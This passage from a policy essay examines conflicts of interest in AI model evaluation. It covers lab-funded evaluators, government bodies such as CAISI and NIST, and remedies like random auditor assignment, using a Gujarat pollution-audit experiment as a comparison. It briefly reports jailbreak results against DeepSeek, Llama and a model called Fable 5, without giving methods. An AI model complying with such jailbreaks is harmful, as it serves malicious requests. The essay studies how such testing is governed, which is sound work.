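Labs have started to write their own rules about independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a consulting firm that also sells services built on Claude. This gives it a commercial tie to Anthropic that METR doesn't have, although nobody has shown that the tie affected an evaluation, and Accenture is big enough to survive losing the partnership.

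Anthropic had also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, President Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants stricter terms across the auditing market. Its paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to labs, that standard contracts prevent labs from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that staff observe a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a lab it has examined. AVERI also wants the field to look for ways of paying auditors that don't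 make them directly dependent on the company they audit.

These proposals would reduce a lab's control over an auditor's income and career. They would do less to secure access, because even a financially independent auditor can't examine a model the lab won't share. Standard contracts could help if they also set a minimum level of access and limited what a lab may cut.

### Governments with several jobs

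A government that tests a model may also be its customer, its regulator and its promoter abroad. A department that has adopted a model may not want to learn that it is unsafe. Officials who approved its release have a reason to play down flaws found later, and those competing with China have a reason to publicize flaws in Chinese models first. An intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret for its own use, as the NSA did with a flaw in Windows.

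CAISI, now called CAISSI, is poorly placed to resist these pressures. ABC News reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute has since also served as acting director.

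The lack of money also gives the labs some influence. Anthropic says it promised in June to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and to send its own technical staff to work alongside the evaluators. This could make the tests much better, but an agency with a tiny budget would then rely on computing power from a company it was testing.

The center's chain of command has moved closer to the White House too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the change to difficulty coordinating with the Commerce Department. Supporters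 think it could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry. So far the evidence shows that officials have the opportunity to do this but does not show that they have changed a result.

The evidence about what gets published is stronger. In September 2025 CAISI released an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The report named the American models, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but presented them as the standard DeepSeek had failed to meet. The joint report on Kimi K3 in July 2026,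 published despite the halt to CAISI's reports, again publicized a Chinese model's safeguard failures.

Nobody has shown that any of these numbers are wrong, but the selection of results is skewed. A reader of CAISI's recent publications would learn far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones. Chinese models may deserve the attention because many American businesses run them without much testing of their own, but that would be a reason to publish both sets of results.

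This problem predates the present administration. In October 2024, NIST supported a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Participants attacked AI systems including Meta's open model Llama and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, including leaking personal information. The exercise also revealed weaknesses in NIST's framework for managing AI risk. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that NIST had finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but never published it. People familiar with the matter said the agency had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. One of them said publishing papers had already become very difficult under President Biden.

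NIST had little reason to protect Meta in particular, and the flaws were less dangerous than a way to get weapons advice. The report seems to have gone unpublished because releasing it was politically awkward. If the sources are right, this is the clearest case here of a government suppressing a red-teaming result, and it happened without a lab needing to ask.

Britain provides some evidence that a government body can report against its own interest. UK AISI sits in a ministry that also courts AI investment, and the British government has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those ties give the institute a motive to be gentle, but its reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra were not. It also reported that its own cyber evaluation had failed, though many people outside the institute already knew this, so it may not have been able to stay completely silent.

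### The Pentagon dispute and the export controls

In 2026 Anthropic dealt with the American government in most of these roles at once. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* traces the break between them to the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

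The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes two rulings on that dispute in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, partly because Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Neither case was about a red-teaming result, but after the California ruling, a lab could reasonably fear that officials would use a finding to punish it for something else.

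The dispute also affected the NSA, whose director decides which models come under the June executive order's review. Nextgov reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5, so the agency responsible for selecting models for review was also a frustrated customer.

The export controls of 12 June are a harder case. Officials did publicly cite a test result as their reason. David Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. By his account, quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

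The formal order was much less specific. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source as saying that officials had telephoned at 1 p.m. that day about a "national security threat" without explaining it. The letter came more than four hours later.

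Officials also gave other reasons for the controls. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in its reaction had led to them (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a fear that China could obtain the model and copy it. These reasons are compatible with Sacks's account, but a ban on every foreign national fits a worry about China better than a worry about a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well.

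Amazon, the source of the main finding, had conflicting interests. It has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, but it also builds competing models. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* relays a claim that at least five other companies contacted officials within a day. Several warnings are stronger evidence than one, unless they all repeated the same report.

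An independent check could have settled much of this. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes officials who regarded Amazon's findings as "proof". We Got This Covered, an entertainment site and a weak source for this, reports a White House official's claim that the NSA had verified them. The NSA has published no assessment to compare with Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic asked an outside security expert to review the report, but it chose the reviewer itself.

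On 30 June Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had also tested the safeguards, both the old and the new versions, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public got this government finding from the company that benefited from it. CAISI's full results might have included reservations that Anthropic left out, or might have shown that the controls were never necessary. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's own statement was no substitute, because he was speaking as both regulator and promoter. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which he described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

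The evidence shows that the government imposed the drastic June controls based on a private finding, and that neither the finding nor the government's check of it was open to outside review. It doesn't establish that the controls were retaliation.

### Independent researchers

Researchers who work for neither a lab nor a government have weaker institutional ties, but they still need credit, grants and jobs. Researchers in other fields have measured how two of these needs affect reporting.

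*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed a set of studies that had all passed the same review before they began. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, so most of the bias arose before any journal editor saw a paper. Red teaming probably has the same problem. A researcher who breaks a model can publish a paper and build a reputation, while one who tries for a month and fails has little to show for it. Failed attacks are evidence that a safeguard works, so leaving them out makes models look easier to break than they are.

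The hope of a job pushes the other way. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit-rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated gave those companies more favourable ratings before the move than other agencies did. AI researchers face a similar temptation, because labs pay far more than universities and non-profits and run fellowships that can lead to jobs. There appears to be no comparable study of AI red teamers, so this temptation has not been shown to distort their findings.

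The pressure to exaggerate and the pressure to stay quiet don't cancel out. A young researcher might exaggerate a dramatic jailbreak that any lab would admire and stay quiet about a lab's slow response to it. Readers can correct for the exaggeration more easily, because other people can test a published jailbreak but can't check a complaint that nobody made.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on how to make inspectors more honest comes from Gujarat, in western India. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

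Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the experiment changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers remeasured a random sample of the readings.
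- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the plants where the new rules applied, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

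Plants also cut their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Honest reports changed behaviour because the regulator tended to punish extreme violations. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits generally.

The Gujarat audit experiment is strong evidence that letting clients choose and pay their inspectors can corrupt the reports, and that better rules can largely repair the damage. It is a less reliable guide to AI. Gujarat's regulator could make a plant accept an assigned auditor, while American labs can decline a test. Random assignment was also easy in Gujarat because there were hundreds of plants and many auditors. Only a few organizations can red team an advanced model well, and they specialize in different dangers, so random assignment could send a cyberattack expert to run a test on biological weapons.

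Rechecking is also harder. An engineer can return to the same chimney, but a lab may replace a model within weeks, and an attack that works once may fail on the next attempt. Suppose that, in the invented case, an evaluator reports 8 harmful answers to 100 questions, and a second team with 100 new questions of equal difficulty gets 15. Even if both were honest, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. If each team used 1,000 questions and found the same rates, the gap would almost never arise by chance. A recheck therefore needs a large set of questions and a preserved copy of the model.

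The last difference may be the most important. Auditors in Gujarat wrote down false numbers, and a second measurement showed that they were false. The documented problems in AI testing are mostly omissions, such as missing evidence, withheld reports and claims an evaluator decided not to make. Remeasuring a published score won't reveal any of these.

### Testing the remedies

With pooled funding, testers would at least no longer have individual labs as clients. Labs could pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and an independent board could commission the tests. American accounting partly works this way. Since 2002, public companies have had to fund an oversight board that inspects auditors' work, though each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. A pool would make it safer for Apollo to offend any single lab. It would do little for METR, which takes no fees, and the labs could still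 lobby together against the fund if its tests embarrassed them all.

Random assignment would stop a lab from choosing a friendly evaluator and let the evaluator write its report without worrying about whether the lab will invite it back. Because so few teams are qualified, the board would have to draw from a short list for each subject. It could still assign the rechecks entirely at random, since repeating a test takes less specialized skill than designing one.

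Disclosed redactions already work in a limited way. Without METR's new right, readers of its November assessment would not have known that most of the best evidence was missing. But a notice that evidence is missing doesn't replace the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader objection to relying on an evaluator's judgement. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to "verify" or "audit" a lab's claims in a settled way. Other researchers have to see the evidence before they can develop standards. If she is right, an honest evaluator with secret evidence is only a partial solution. A lab should have to give a reason for each redaction and a date when it expires, because information that would help a rival this year may be worthless next year.

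Whistleblowers can reveal what formal disclosures omit. The public learned of NIST's unpublished report and CAISSI's new reporting line because people spoke to journalists anonymously. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. Labs have also discouraged people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after *Vox* reported on it. Legal protection would help, especially for the contractors California's law leaves out, but whistleblowing will still miss a lot because it depends on people risking their careers.

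A more routine safeguard is to give the full report to a second holder. Suppose any one holder has a 60% chance of burying an embarrassing report. If two holders decide independently, the chance that both bury it is 36%, and with three holders the chance is about 22%. If one White House can put pressure on all of them, the chance stays at 60%. The second holder should therefore answer to a different authority. It could be the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, or an institute in another country if the test is American. It would also need a duty to publish a safe summary if the first holder missed a deadline, since permission to read the report would not change much.

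The table applies these remedies to the cases above.

| What happened | Pooled pay and random assignment | Disclosed redactions | Whistleblower channel | Second holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR left out some unflattering claims | Might help | Wouldn't help, since nobody cut anything | Might help | Helps only if it receives the working notes |
| Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence | Wouldn't help | Told readers about the gap | Hardly needed | Could judge whether the cuts were fair |
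| NIST didn't publish its 2024 report | Wouldn't help | Wouldn't help | Leaks revealed it about ten months after the exercise | Could have published a summary |
| CAISI stopped reporting on models | Wouldn't help | Wouldn't help | Could reveal that results exist | Could publish a summary |
| Officials relied on an unpublished check of Amazon's finding | Wouldn't help | Wouldn't help | Could reveal a disagreement inside government | Could compare the check with Anthropic's |

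The reforms with the best experimental support help least in these cases, because the problem in Gujarat was false measurement, and here it is mostly that people stayed silent. A second holder helps in more of them, but nobody has tried it on a red-teaming report, and it creates another copy of the findings that could be stolen. The second holder could manage with the scores, the severity judgement and the written report, while the attack method and the prompts stay with the labs and the original tester. A foreign institute would rarely qualify to hold classified findings, and the Government Accountability Office would need cleared staff who understand language models.
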